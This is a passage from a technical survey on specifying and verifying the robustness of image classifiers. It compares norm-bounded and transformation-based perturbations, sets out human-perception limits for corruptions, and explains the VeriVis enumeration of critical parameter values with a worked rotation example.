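| StAdv | 83.3 | 77.6 | 1.5 | 69.8 | 13.4 | 81.5 |

The network trained against L-infinity changes kept 43.5% accuracy under StAdv, far more than the one trained against L2 changes. But the network trained against StAdv almost always failed under L-infinity changes. Protection was unequal even between the two norms, since L-infinity training helped against L2 changes but L2 training hardly helped against L-infinity changes. The L-infinity network withstood every attack in the comparison on 13.2% of images, while the other networks did so on about 1% or less.

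The StAdv result seems to conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' result for rotations. One possible reason is that StAdv moves pixels only slightly, so pixel values in smooth areas change little, while a 30-degree rotation rearranges almost the whole image. Developers should therefore be careful about treating "spatial robustness" as a single quality.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines transfer on a much larger scale. The researchers adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small image datasets, using two versions of adversarial training and three training schedules, for a total of 1,440 combinations. All of them trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The researchers then measured accuracy in five conditions: unchanged images, L1 attacks (the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), L2 attacks, L-infinity attacks, and eleven common corruptions such as snow,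 blur, noise and contrast changes.

For each collection, the 80 classifiers from the longest full training schedule were ranked in each of the five conditions. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.795, where 1 is the maximum. It was 0.850 for large networks and 0.611 for small ones. On two of the six collections, the best classifier was more than 80% accurate in every condition.

This suggests that a developer who picks the classifier with the best norm robustness will often also get one that performs well on images with snow and blur. The comparison doesn't show that norm training caused this, because every classifier had received it, and a generally better network could rank higher in all five conditions. The corruptions also didn't include rotations or shifts, which caused the trouble in 2017. A tested level of blur is also far easier to withstand than the worst blur an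 attacker could choose from a range.

Other defences build the transformation into the classifier or its training. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, networks whose structure makes their internal features rotate with the picture are significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks. The work uses a model of the expected variation, such as a transformation T, to generate worst-case training examples without changing the network's structure. Both approaches require the developer to know in advance which changes to prepare for.

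### Do norms measure what people see?

Researchers often justify a norm budget by saying that small distances keep the picture looking the same. This is true for very small distances, but a picture can also look the same at a large distance, as the striped picture shows. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a change with a small norm can also greatly alter what a person sees. Norms treat all pixels alike, while people pay more attention to some, such as those that form edges.

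*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested whether pixel norms match human perception in a behavioural study. No pixel norm did, from the one that counts changed pixels to the one that measures the largest change. Three more elaborate measures also failed, including one that compares images by their representations inside a neural network. The paper also surveyed 32 publications and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception.

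A newer approach is to learn the distance measure. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits the attacker with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to two pictures. In a study with human participants, the version based on AlexNet, an older network, best approximated human judgements of the measures tested. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) finds that imperceptible changes can fool the network inside such a measure, reversing which pictures it rates as more alike while people's opinion stays the same. A safety property based on a learned distance would have the same weakness, so its set could leave out pictures that look identical to the original.

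### Separating changes that keep the label from changes that alter it

For a safety property, it matters more that a changed image still shows the same thing than that it looks the same. A heavily blurred stop sign looks different from a sharp one, but it is still a stop sign. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a distance called projected displacement, which measures how far a change moves an image towards another class.

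Noise, motion blur and stronger colours can each change a photograph of a rose hip by an L-infinity distance of 240 out of 255, and it still shows a rose hip. Another change of the same size turns it into a picture of a different class. An L-infinity budget therefore cannot allow the first three changes and exclude the fourth.

In their definition, a direction u is unsafe for a picture x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance to the point where that happens. The threat of a change δ is then

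threat(x, δ) = max over all unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the picture in direction u. Movement away from another class counts as zero. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, with this exact definition, the true label never changes within a budget of 1. Requiring a classifier to keep the same answer within that budget therefore never forces it to be wrong.

Nobody knows the exact boundary between stop signs and everything else, so the practical version uses training images. It treats every direction from x towards a selected image of another class as unsafe, and g is half the distance to that image. For ImageNet, the method selects 50 images from each class.

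For example, take the two-pixel picture (100, 150) and suppose the only picture of another class is (160, 150). The two pictures are 60 steps apart, so g is 30. Adding 30 to the first pixel has a threat of 30/30 = 1. Subtracting 30 from the first pixel, or adding 30 to the second, has a threat of 0, although all three changes have the same L2 and L-infinity size. The threat therefore depends on the direction of the change (anisotropy). It also depends on the starting picture (locality). From (140, 150), the other class is 20 steps away and g is 10, so adding 30 to the first pixel has a threat of 3.

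Muthukumar and colleagues tested projected displacement on ImageNet with 150 common corruptions (30 types at five levels of severity), each applied to 5,000 images. They treated the corruptions as label-preserving changes, and the differences between pairs of images from different classes as label-changing ones. Any L-infinity budget that excluded the label-changing differences also excluded several of the corruptions. With projected displacement, they could choose a budget that excluded the label-changing differences and included most of the corruptions. DreamSim, a learned measure tuned on human judgements of similarity, did about as well, but it requires large pretrained networks and human data.

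They then attacked six published robust classifiers with an L-infinity budget of 16 steps, first alone and then with a limit on projected displacement. Adding the limit raised the best classifier's accuracy from 25% to 32% and that of another, XCiT-L12, from 4% to 17%. Some increase was to be expected, since a second limit can only remove pictures from the attacker's set. XCiT-L12's move from last place to fifth is more informative. These accuracies may still be too high, because the researchers adapted existing attacks instead of designing new ones for this set.

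The practical version loses the exact version's guarantee because a change can alter the label without moving the picture towards any of the selected training pictures, and the measure may then rate it as harmless. The 50 pictures per class and the factor of one half are rules of thumb, and the researchers call their cut-off between low and high threat coarse. The comparison of corruptions uses averages over many pictures, so it doesn't guarantee the right result for each one. Some severe weather and digital effects removed most of the useful information, so it is doubtful that they preserved the label.

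Projected displacement estimates which changes a classifier ought to tolerate, while T and C describe which changes an attacker can make. An attacker restricted to a low-threat set can still choose noise pixel by pixel, which someone tilting a camera cannot do.

### The case for norm balls

Goodfellow gives the best-known defence of norm balls, though he also calls them a toy game and irrelevant for most practical purposes. Testing a classifier on a new picture requires the right label, and asking people to label every attack picture is slow and expensive. Within a small enough ball, the researcher can reuse the original picture's label. Goodfellow wants epsilon to be as large as possible without changing the class, so that the test covers more pictures. He doesn't think it matters whether people can see the change.

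This purpose also explains Goodfellow's preference for L-infinity over L2. He compared handwritten digits, leaving out 1s because many look like 7s. Under L2, the closest pair from different classes was a 4 and a 9, which were 2.83 apart. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel was still clearly a 4, but its L2 distance from the original was 4.8, so an L2 ball large enough to include the noise would also contain the 9. Under L-infinity, the noise had a size of only 0.3, while the closest pair from different classes was 0.76 apart.

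Norm balls also make results easy to compare. Research groups that use the same images, norm and budget test the same set of perturbed images, whereas groups that all allow 30-degree rotations may still fill the empty corners differently. Accuracy dropped significantly when Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on images with one type of corner filling (black or mirrored content) and tested it on images with the other. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under fixed norm budgets. Such a ranking would not be possible if each developer chose their own transformations and ranges.

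The strongest practical argument for norm bounds is that the developer doesn't have to guess which transformation will occur. A proof for an L-infinity ball of 8 covers sensor noise, compression, a slightly dirty lens, any combination of these, and even effects that nobody has thought of or knows how to program, as long as no pixel value changes by more than 8. A proof for rotations covers only rotations computed in one particular way. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* makes the same point about training, noting that developers can rarely anticipate every change a system will meet after deployment.

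The protection covers many kinds of change, but only up to 8 steps per pixel, so it excludes most changes of daylight and stickers that alter a few pixels completely. Goodfellow reports that defences have not generalised beyond the ball they were built for. One classifier of handwritten digits withstood months of public attacks within its L-infinity ball, but researchers broke it by switching to the L1 norm.

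A developer can also combine the two sets by letting the attacker first transform the picture and then add a small change to every pixel:

x′ = T(x; c) + δ, with c in C and no value of δ larger than epsilon in size

When δ = 0, the combined set is the ordinary transformation set. If C includes the unchanged picture, the combined set also contains the whole norm ball. A proof for the combined set would therefore cover both attackers, as well as one who tilts the sign and then relies on sensor noise. Engstrom and colleagues regard this combination as the next step towards a suitable notion of similarity. In their experiments, the accuracy losses from the two kinds of change were roughly additive.

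## Which changes, and how much of each, should the attacker be allowed?

If a developer makes the parameter range too narrow, the proof leaves out changes that an attacker or the weather will make. If she makes it too wide, some pictures in the range no longer show a sign, and no classifier can satisfy the property. The right range depends on who or what changes the picture, and on how much we can reasonably expect a classifier to recognise.

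### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by action space, meaning the inputs an attacker can submit. The table lists their five action spaces, with a matching transformation set where one exists.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example | Transformation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given image, changed in ways that no person can detect | no convincing one found | a very narrow range, such as a one-pixel shift |
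| Content-preserving perturbation | a given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | illegally streaming a boxing match | cropping, rotation or recolouring with a wide range |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks genuine to a person | a banned visitor passing a face camera while guards watch | none |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the required content | advertising spam in the form of a picture | none |
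| Unconstrained input | anything | a thief unlocking a stolen phone | none |

A transformation set needs a starting image, so it fits only attackers who have to modify a given image. A spammer doesn't have to, because he designs his advertisement from scratch to get past the filter. In the face-camera example, any member of a banned group can try to get in, wearing any disguise that leaves the face mostly visible. A developer could still photograph each member and prove that adding a certain pair of glasses never hides their identity from the camera, but the proof would cover only those photographs and those glasses.

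For the stolen phone, the input set would contain every possible image. The output condition would have to forbid unlocking for all of them except pictures of the owner, and nobody can write down such a complete specification.

An attacker who can choose his own images may not need to change them at all. He can submit ordinary pictures and hope that the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Every classifier that makes mistakes on ordinary pictures is vulnerable to this attack, and many defences against small perturbations make it easier by increasing the number of such mistakes.

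At the other extreme, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make changes that nobody can detect, but found no convincing example. Undetectable changes are also hard to define, because detection depends on how long a person looks and whether they have a reason to look for differences. Small norm balls are the usual way to specify them, although norms measure perceived similarity poorly.

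Transformation sets best describe the content-preserving attacker. The person streaming the boxing match has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video, and his viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. Attackers already use such large, obvious changes, including filming a television screen. In a July 2026 audit, *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues found commercial image-moderation services sensitive to simple transformations too.

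However, no list of transformations includes every change that preserves the content. For example, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the handwritten-digit classifier that had withstood public attacks within its L-infinity ball. They changed only background pixels that were not next to a digit's strokes. The digits remained easy to read, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A proof of robustness to rotation, blur and brightness changes would not have covered this attack.

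### The fallen stop sign

Papers on small perturbations often use the motivating example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to stop. Gilmer and colleagues ask why someone who wants to cause a crash wouldn't just put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning, whereas a subtle alteration takes effort and expertise and may fail on the car's actual classifier, in different light or from another angle.

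This argument about incentives is persuasive. Someone who only wants cars to miss the sign will choose the easiest method that works, and a classifier that withstands every subtle alteration will not stop him. The fallen sign may not cause a classification error, because if no sign is visible, the classifier is right to report none, and the car drives on. The car therefore needs some other protection, and would need it even if there were no attackers. Gilmer and colleagues point out that signs blow over in the wind, that some junctions lack the signs they should have, and that pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them.

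The argument is much weaker against properties for visible transformations, such as tilting a sign by up to 15 degrees, because these properties don't assume that the attacker has to be subtle. Signs also tilt, fade and disappear into haze without an attacker. Whether the classifier can read a tilted sign doesn't depend on how easily a vandal could knock it down, and Gilmer and colleagues themselves recommend more work on naturally occurring changes. The argument also depends on the attacker's goal. The person streaming the boxing match has no equivalent of knocking over the sign, because his viewers still need to see the fight.

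Some attackers also want to avoid blame. People will notice a fallen sign and report it, but a sign turned by a few degrees could pass for storm damage. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. They don't regard this as a strict limit, since an attacker whose subtle change fails can still try an obvious one. They also doubt that a subtle attack would need machine learning. For example, a driver who wants to evade traffic cameras has a reason to keep his number plate looking normal in case the police stop him, but simulated mud would be enough.

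An attacker who wants his changes to look accidental has to keep them within the range that wear and weather produce, so a developer could use that range in the property. For example, if untouched signs in a city tilt by up to 5 degrees, the attacker has to stay within 5 degrees too. The property must hold for every angle in the range, because he can pick the one that fools the classifier.

### Attackers and weather

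When image changes come from weather or faulty sensors, no one is searching for a setting that makes the classifier fail, so a developer may care more about how often errors occur than about whether one is possible. If p(c) is the probability that setting c occurs, the error rate for an image x is the sum of p(c) over the settings that cause an error on x. The worst-case property requires that no such setting exist.

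For example, suppose a developer divides haze into 200 levels and the classifier fails only at the 20 densest. The error rate is 10% if all the levels are equally common, 1% in a dry region where haze that dense makes up 1% of conditions, and perhaps 50% in a foggy valley. The worst-case property is false in all three cases.

If the property is true, however, the error rate is zero in all three places and stays zero if the climate changes or the manufacturer starts selling the car in another country. This is a good reason to want a worst-case property even without an attacker. An average always depends on an assumption about p(c), which is often a guess. The two studies of human recognition described below weight every setting or every degree of damage equally, though both mention heavy snow as a case where the weights should depend on where the system operates.

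A worst-case property is also useful when a system faces the same task very often. If a car has a one-in-a-million chance of misreading each sign it passes, a fleet that passes a million signs has about a 63% chance of at least one error, assuming errors are independent. Errors can also repeat. If a loose camera mount settles at a harmful angle, the car may misread the same sign every morning, even though most angles are harmless.

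However, protecting a classifier against the worst case can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. Goodfellow compares an undefended ImageNet classifier with one trained to resist norm-bounded attacks. The defended classifier makes fewer mistakes under attack but more on unchanged pictures, so it is more accurate overall only if attacks make up at least 7.1% of its inputs. This calculation treats all errors as equally costly and assumes that both classifiers would face the same share of attacks, although attackers may prefer the more vulnerable one. A better attack could reduce either classifier's accuracy, so the true break-even point could be higher or lower.

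Average accuracy is probably enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs, because attacks are rare and errors do little harm, but a single error by a system that reads road signs can kill someone.

### Limited tries

A white-box attacker can look for a harmful setting on his own computer, but a black-box attacker has to experiment on the real system. Suppose a transformation has 200 settings and 20 of them cause an error. A random try then fails with probability 0.9. Ten independent tries all fail with probability 0.9^10, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

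1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The table shows how this probability grows with the number of tries.

| Random tries | Probability of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 44 | 99% |

An attacker who never repeats a setting does slightly better, with about a 66% chance of succeeding within ten tries. He is certain to succeed by the 181st try, because only 180 settings are harmless.

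If only one of the 200 settings caused an error, ten independent tries would have a 5% chance of finding it. The worst-case property is false in both cases, so to estimate the danger from an attacker with ten tries, the developer also needs to know how many settings cause an error.

Real attacks can succeed in as few tries as this example suggests. Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the handwritten-digit classifier by drawing a line at a random angle across each picture. The median number of tries before an error was six, which is about what we would expect if each try had a one-in-nine chance of fooling the classifier on every picture, though some digits are surely easier to attack than others.

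A system can limit the number of tries. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban a user after the first attempt to upload a forbidden picture. The attacker would then have one try per account, with a 10% chance of success in the example above. But he could still practise on other networks. Goodfellow cites an experiment in which researchers designed images to fool four networks and then tested them on a fifth. Depending on the network, 94 to 100% of the images fooled it too. These images contained pixel-by-pixel changes, so the result doesn't show that an angle that is harmful for one network is also harmful for another.

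An attacker needs only one picture that fools the classifier because, as Goodfellow notes, the attacker can submit that picture every time they use the system. A classifier that fails at 10% of settings can therefore fail on all of this attacker's inputs.

For weather, the formula can mislead in the other direction, because repeated pictures are rarely independent. A car approaching a sign in thick fog may take thirty pictures of it, all at nearly the same haze level. If the classifier fails at that level, it may get all thirty wrong, and if it doesn't, the thirty pictures give it few more chances to fail.

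### Choosing the transformations

A developer can find relevant transformations by working through a list of hazards. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision. The checklist covers light sources, the medium that light passes through, the object, the observer (here, the camera) and the algorithm. For example, one entry is an out-of-focus camera, which corresponds to blur. Hu and colleagues removed entries that a change to a single image cannot represent, such as those about the algorithm, several cameras or time, which left 954 of the 1,470 entries.

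They then examined 50 transformations from two software libraries and matched 45 of them to hazards on the checklist. Of these, 31 could produce a continuous range of changes. Hu and colleagues chose eight for their experiments, each for a different hazard: changes to the red, green and blue values, contrast, brightness, random colour changes, defocus blur, frost, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise (random changes to each pixel).

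The checklist makes a developer less likely to forget a common hazard, but it was not designed to predict what an inventive attacker will do. Gilmer and colleagues propose that the developer draw up several families of content-preserving changes, leave one or more out of training, and measure the classifier's accuracy on the omitted families. This gives some indication of how accurate the classifier would be on a change that nobody thought of.

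The test works only if the omitted changes are new to the classifier. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that large collections of web pictures already contain noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage. A network trained on such a collection has seen blur even if its developer never added any. Li and colleagues therefore designed six highly artificial distortions, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures and one that changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. No camera would produce these, so they are useful for measuring generalisation but a poor basis for a property about driving.

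### Until the label changes

The range allowed for a transformation should stop before the transformation changes what the picture shows. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a property that allows this rotation and requires the classifier to keep labeling the image "6" requires a mistake. Goodfellow applies the same rule to limits on the norm of a perturbation.

The limit differs from class to class. A handwritten 0 or 8 still reads as the same digit after half a turn. The developer can give each class its own range, or use the narrowest range for all classes. The limit can also be gradual. A 6 turned by 20 degrees is clearly a 6, but at 120 degrees people may disagree.

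For haze, this rule works only if the developer decides what the label describes. If the label describes the object in front of the camera, no amount of haze changes it, because a stop sign in thick fog is still a stop sign. But at the highest haze level the picture is blank, and a classifier could get it right only by answering "stop" to every blank picture. The developer therefore has to ask how much haze makes the sign in the picture unrecognisable.

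### What people can still recognise

Hu and colleagues answer this question with experiments on people. They argue that a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the classifier's either. About 2,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. The experiments used 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures for each of the eight transformations, and five people judged each picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

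They did not define the permitted range directly by the transformation's setting, because the same setting can have opposite effects on different pictures. Extra brightness makes a dark picture easier to recognise but a bright one harder. Instead, they used a similarity score called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original picture's visual information remains. In its main case, their measure of visual change is

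Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

The measure is 0 for changes that are invisible or improve the picture, and 1 when no visual information remains.

Hu and colleagues grouped the pictures by Δv and used a statistical test to find the Δv at which people did significantly worse. They found one limit for accuracy and another for consistency, which is whether people gave the same answer for the original and the changed picture. The table gives some of these limits for ImageNet photographs and for the much smaller CIFAR10 pictures.

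| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR10, accuracy | CIFAR10, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

To use the limit of 0.84 for frost in a safety property, a developer can define the parameter range separately for each image x:

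C(x) = {c : Δv(x, T(x; c)) ≤ 0.84}

Two pictures can then have different ranges of c but the same limit on visual damage.

The limits are uncertain for several reasons. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and a driver usually has longer, so the experiment may underestimate what people can recognise. On the other hand, it is easier to tell whether a picture contains a car than to tell a 30 sign from an 80 sign, so the limits may be far too generous for road signs. A larger study could also detect smaller drops in performance, which would lower the limits even if people's eyesight stayed the same. The limits for contrast look particularly unstable, because consistency fell long before accuracy on ImageNet but after it on CIFAR10.

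The limits are also based on average accuracy. Frost below 0.84 did not significantly reduce people's accuracy across a group of pictures, but people may still have failed on some of them. A worst-case property with this range would require the classifier to succeed on every picture, which is more than the participants achieved. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that the classifier's average accuracy on changed pictures within the limit be at least as high as its accuracy on the originals. A classifier can meet this requirement while getting some changed pictures wrong.

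None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some fell only slightly short. Gaussian noise, for example, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 99.53% to 99.08%. The test is strict because it requires statistical evidence that accuracy did not fall at all. A classifier that was exactly as accurate on changed pictures as on originals would pass only about one time in twenty. Some CIFAR10 classifiers had more serious problems, including one that lost eight percentage points of accuracy under changes in contrast.

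Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis with two random subsets, each containing 60% of the pictures, and obtained similar curves. They conclude that a developer can reuse the limits for other pictures from the same source, such as road scenes from one region taken with similar cameras. Reusing the limits avoids the expense of new experiments, but the differences between the ImageNet and CIFAR10 columns show that they don't apply to pictures from other sources.

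*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 14 changes, 16 kinds of object and 7,718 participants. People's accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and then rapidly. The turning point differed between most of the changes, but it was about the same across four types of noise, and across five types of blur. A developer could therefore measure people's tolerance for one of these types of noise and reuse it for the others. Classifiers still need a separate test for each type of noise, because most of those tested were more robust to one type than to another that affected people in the same way.

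Shen and colleagues also show why a few fixed settings are not enough. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of damaged images, has five levels for each type of damage. For motion blur, these levels covered only 33% of the scale of visual change, while randomly chosen settings covered 97%. Testing random settings can still miss a single harmful value, as any test can.

Both studies are limited by VIF, which works for changes such as noise, blur and brightness but not for geometric changes. A sign tilted by 5 degrees can get a poor score even though people can still read it easily. For rotation, shear or a shifted camera, the developer has to measure directly how well people recognize images at different angles or distances, or find another score.

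Human recognition is also a debatable standard. Shen and colleagues found that none of their 21 networks matched people's accuracy over the full range of damage, although the best three beat people on pictures with very heavy Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues, using artificial distortions, found instead that the best networks matched or beat the best participants. Their 19 participants classified 11,400 pictures in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one. A likely reason for the different result is that Li and colleagues tested newer networks and deliberately included distortions that people find hard. The longer viewing time cannot explain the networks' success, because it should have helped the people.

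Human recognition is a sensible minimum standard, but if a classifier can recognise a sign that people can't, the standard can be higher. Goodfellow also objects in principle to defining the right answer by human perception, since people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. For most photographs, though, human labels are the best approximation available.

### Operating conditions and standards

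Developers can also base the range on the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as the weather, light, distances and camera angles. If the manufacturer guarantees that a camera mount never moves by more than 1 degree, the range for rotation caused by the mount is −1 to 1 degrees. If the system reads signs from 10 to 40 metres away, a sign's width in the picture varies by a factor of four, and the range for scale has to cover that variation. For fog, the developer needs a physical model to translate "visibility of at least 100 metres" into a maximum haze level.

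This range can determine which classifier a developer should choose. Paterson and colleagues plotted the accuracy of several speed-limit classifiers against the level of haze. The best one on clear pictures got 98.8% right, but another was more accurate above a haze level of about 0.7. That classifier was also more robust to changes in contrast. The results suggest that a car with a haze sensor could switch between classifiers. Norm-based results would not have guided this choice reliably. For one picture, two simpler classifiers failed at the same L-infinity distance, but one withstood twice as much haze as the other.

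The operating conditions may include pictures that people cannot read. If drivers lose sight of signs at a haze level of 0.6 and the car is meant to operate at up to 0.8, widening the range in the safety property would not make the signs visible. The developer can try to build a classifier that does better than people. Otherwise she has to restrict where the car may drive, make it slow down in thick haze, or add another source of information, such as a map.

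Operating conditions do not limit an attacker either. A rule that the car drives only in clear weather does not stop someone from covering the lens with a greasy film. The developer needs a separate range for this attacker, based on what they can do and how long the damage would go unnoticed.

Existing standards give developers limited help with these numbers. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), aviation's minimum performance standards set safety requirements for particular functions but do not consider machine learning. The paper also discusses a survey of ways to specify safety requirements for machine-learned components, but the survey does not explain how to derive them from the whole system's safety objectives. For road vehicles, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) refers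 to ISO 21448:2022, an international standard on the safety of a vehicle's intended functions, and to AMLAS, a guide to assuring machine learning in autonomous systems.

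## Can every transformed image be checked one by one?

Every transformed image can be checked for a single photograph of modest size and a narrow parameter range. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, VeriVis generates about 200 images for changes of brightness and up to 95,496 for rotations of up to 2 degrees, and runs the classifier on each. The method is sound and complete provided that it generates every image the transformation can produce within that range.

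VeriVis needs only black-box access, so Pei and colleagues could also use it on commercial image-recognition services. They report that Reluplex, a white-box verifier from the same year, had handled only networks with five inputs and about 300 neurons. Enumeration also runs the real network, so its results include the effects of rounding errors, which many verifiers ignore by assuming exact arithmetic.

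### From a continuous range to a finite list

There are infinitely many angles between −2 and 2 degrees, but pixel values and positions are whole numbers, so a tiny change of angle usually leaves every pixel in the same place after rounding. Checking every resulting image is practical because one parameter controls all the pixels, unlike in a norm ball.

Brightness is the simplest case. Adding 0.4 to a pixel value of 120 gives 120.4, which rounds to 120. Every original pixel value is a whole number, so the fraction rounds the same way at every pixel, and adding 0.4 has the same effect as adding 0. The 511 whole numbers from −255 to 255 therefore cover all brightness changes, and 201 of them lie between −100 and 100. The paper gives 200, perhaps because it leaves out the unchanged image.

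Pei and colleagues call the values on such a list critical parameter values. They define them as a finite increasing sequence c₁ < c₂ < … < cₙ of values in C, such that every c between two neighbours cᵢ and cᵢ₊₁ satisfies

T(x; c) = T(x; cᵢ) or T(x; c) = T(x; cᵢ₊₁)

A value between two neighbours in the list therefore never produces a new picture. The list must also cover any part of C below c₁ or above cₙ. If the parameter is a pair of numbers, as in shear, the values have no natural increasing order, and the listed values together only have to produce every distinct picture.

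### The algorithm

VeriVis splits each transformation into two functions. The first, dependent pixels, gives the positions in the original image that determine a new pixel. The second, the dependence function, computes the new pixel from the values at those positions. In rotation, each new pixel copies the value of one original pixel. In average smoothing, each new pixel is the average of a square of original pixels.

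The algorithm then builds the list in four steps:

1. Take one position in the new picture and find all the original positions that could determine its value for some c in C.
2. For each of these, calculate a value of c that leads to it.
3. Find all the values that the new pixel could then take, and calculate a value of c for each.
4. Repeat this for every position, discard any c outside C, and sort the rest into one list.

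VeriVis makes one picture for each c on the list, runs the classifier on it and applies the property checker P.

Changing the brightness doesn't move pixels, so only step 3 matters, which calculates c as the new value minus the old one. For rotation, only step 2 matters because pixel values don't change. The list of angles then depends on the picture's size but not its content, so a developer can use it for every photograph of that size. She can also save the rotated pictures and reuse them to check other classifiers.

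### Rotating a picture of nine pixels

For example, in a picture of 3 by 3 pixels, numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, the centre pixel has the position (0, 0), the middle pixel on the right has (1, 0), and the top right pixel has (1, 1). To rotate the picture clockwise by an angle c, a program rotates each position in the new picture anticlockwise by c, rounds to the nearest original position and copies the pixel there.

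Turning the position (1, 0) back by an angle c gives (cos c, sin c). At 30 degrees, the second coordinate reaches 0.5, and the rounded position changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). At 60 degrees, the first coordinate falls to 0.5, and the rounded position becomes (0, 1). The picture can change only when a position crosses a line halfway between pixels.

If a position (i, j) crosses a line at the point (i′, j′), the angle between them follows from the ordinary dot product:

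cos c = (i·i′ + j·j′) / (√(i² + j²) · √(i′² + j′²))

For (1, 0) and the crossing point (√3/2, 1/2), this gives cos c = √3/2, so c is 30 degrees. The corner (1, 1) crosses its first line at (0.5, 1.323), where cos c = (0.5 + 1.323)/2 = 0.911, so c is about 24.3 degrees. The corner crosses another line at about 65.7 degrees.

Both versions of the paper print ij + i′j′ in the numerator instead, which would give 64.3 degrees for the 30-degree crossing. The error is probably in the text rather than in the program, because the number of critical angles in the paper fits the correct geometry, as shown below.

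A quarter turn of the nine-pixel picture passes through five different pictures:

| Angle | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 24.3° | 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 | 7 8 9 |
| 24.3° to 30° | 4 2 2 | 4 5 6 | 8 8 6 |
| 30° to 60° | 4 1 2 | 7 5 3 | 8 9 6 |
| 60° to 65.7° | 4 4 2 | 8 5 2 | 8 6 6 |
| 65.7° to 90° | 7 4 1 | 8 5 2 | 9 6 3 |

A full turn gives 16 different pictures, leaving aside the exact crossing angles. There can be fewer if some pixels have the same value, and a uniformly grey picture gives only 1.

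The example also shows a problem with step 2. Pei and colleagues assume that when several values of c lead to the same result for a pixel, the algorithm picks one at random. This covers every result for each pixel but can miss some versions of the whole picture. For the middle pixel on the right, the algorithm might pick 10, 45 and 80 degrees, one angle for each of its three possible sources. For the top right corner, it might pick 10, 50 and 80 degrees. Neither set includes an angle between 24.3 and 30 degrees or between 60 and 65.7 degrees, so two of the five pictures would be missing.

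For rotation, the paper describes using the crossing angles themselves, but the result at a crossing depends on how the program rounds exact halves. A developer can make the list complete by also testing one angle between each pair of neighbouring crossings and the ends of the range. This roughly doubles the number of pictures.

### How many pictures each transformation needs

The table gives Pei and colleagues' bounds on how the number of critical values grows with the number of pixels, n, and their maximum numbers for the picture sizes and parameter ranges in their experiments. O(n²) means that the number grows at most in proportion to n², and O(1) means that it does not depend on n.

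| Transformation | Growth | 224 × 224 | 299 × 299 | 192 × 256 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average smoothing | O(n) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Median smoothing | O(n) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Erosion | O(n) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dilation | O(n) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Contrast | O(1) | 32,512 | 32,512 | 32,512 | 32,512 |
| Brightness | O(1) | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Occlusion | O(n) | 33,856 | 67,081 | 40,592 | 6,400 |
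| Rotation | O(n²) | 95,496 | 225,552 | 106,722 | 8,370 |
| Shear | O(n³) | 250,000 | 810,000 | 238,824 | 5,140 |
| Scale | O(n²) | 244,036 | 788,544 | 230,580 | 10,000 |
| Translation | O(n) | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Reflection | O(1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers for local filters and translation are the same at every picture size because the experiments fixed their ranges in pixels. They would grow if the developer allowed larger filters or shifts in larger pictures.

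For occlusion, the number follows from the possible positions of the mask. A mask of width w and height h fits into a picture of width W and height H in

(W − w + 1) × (H − h + 1)

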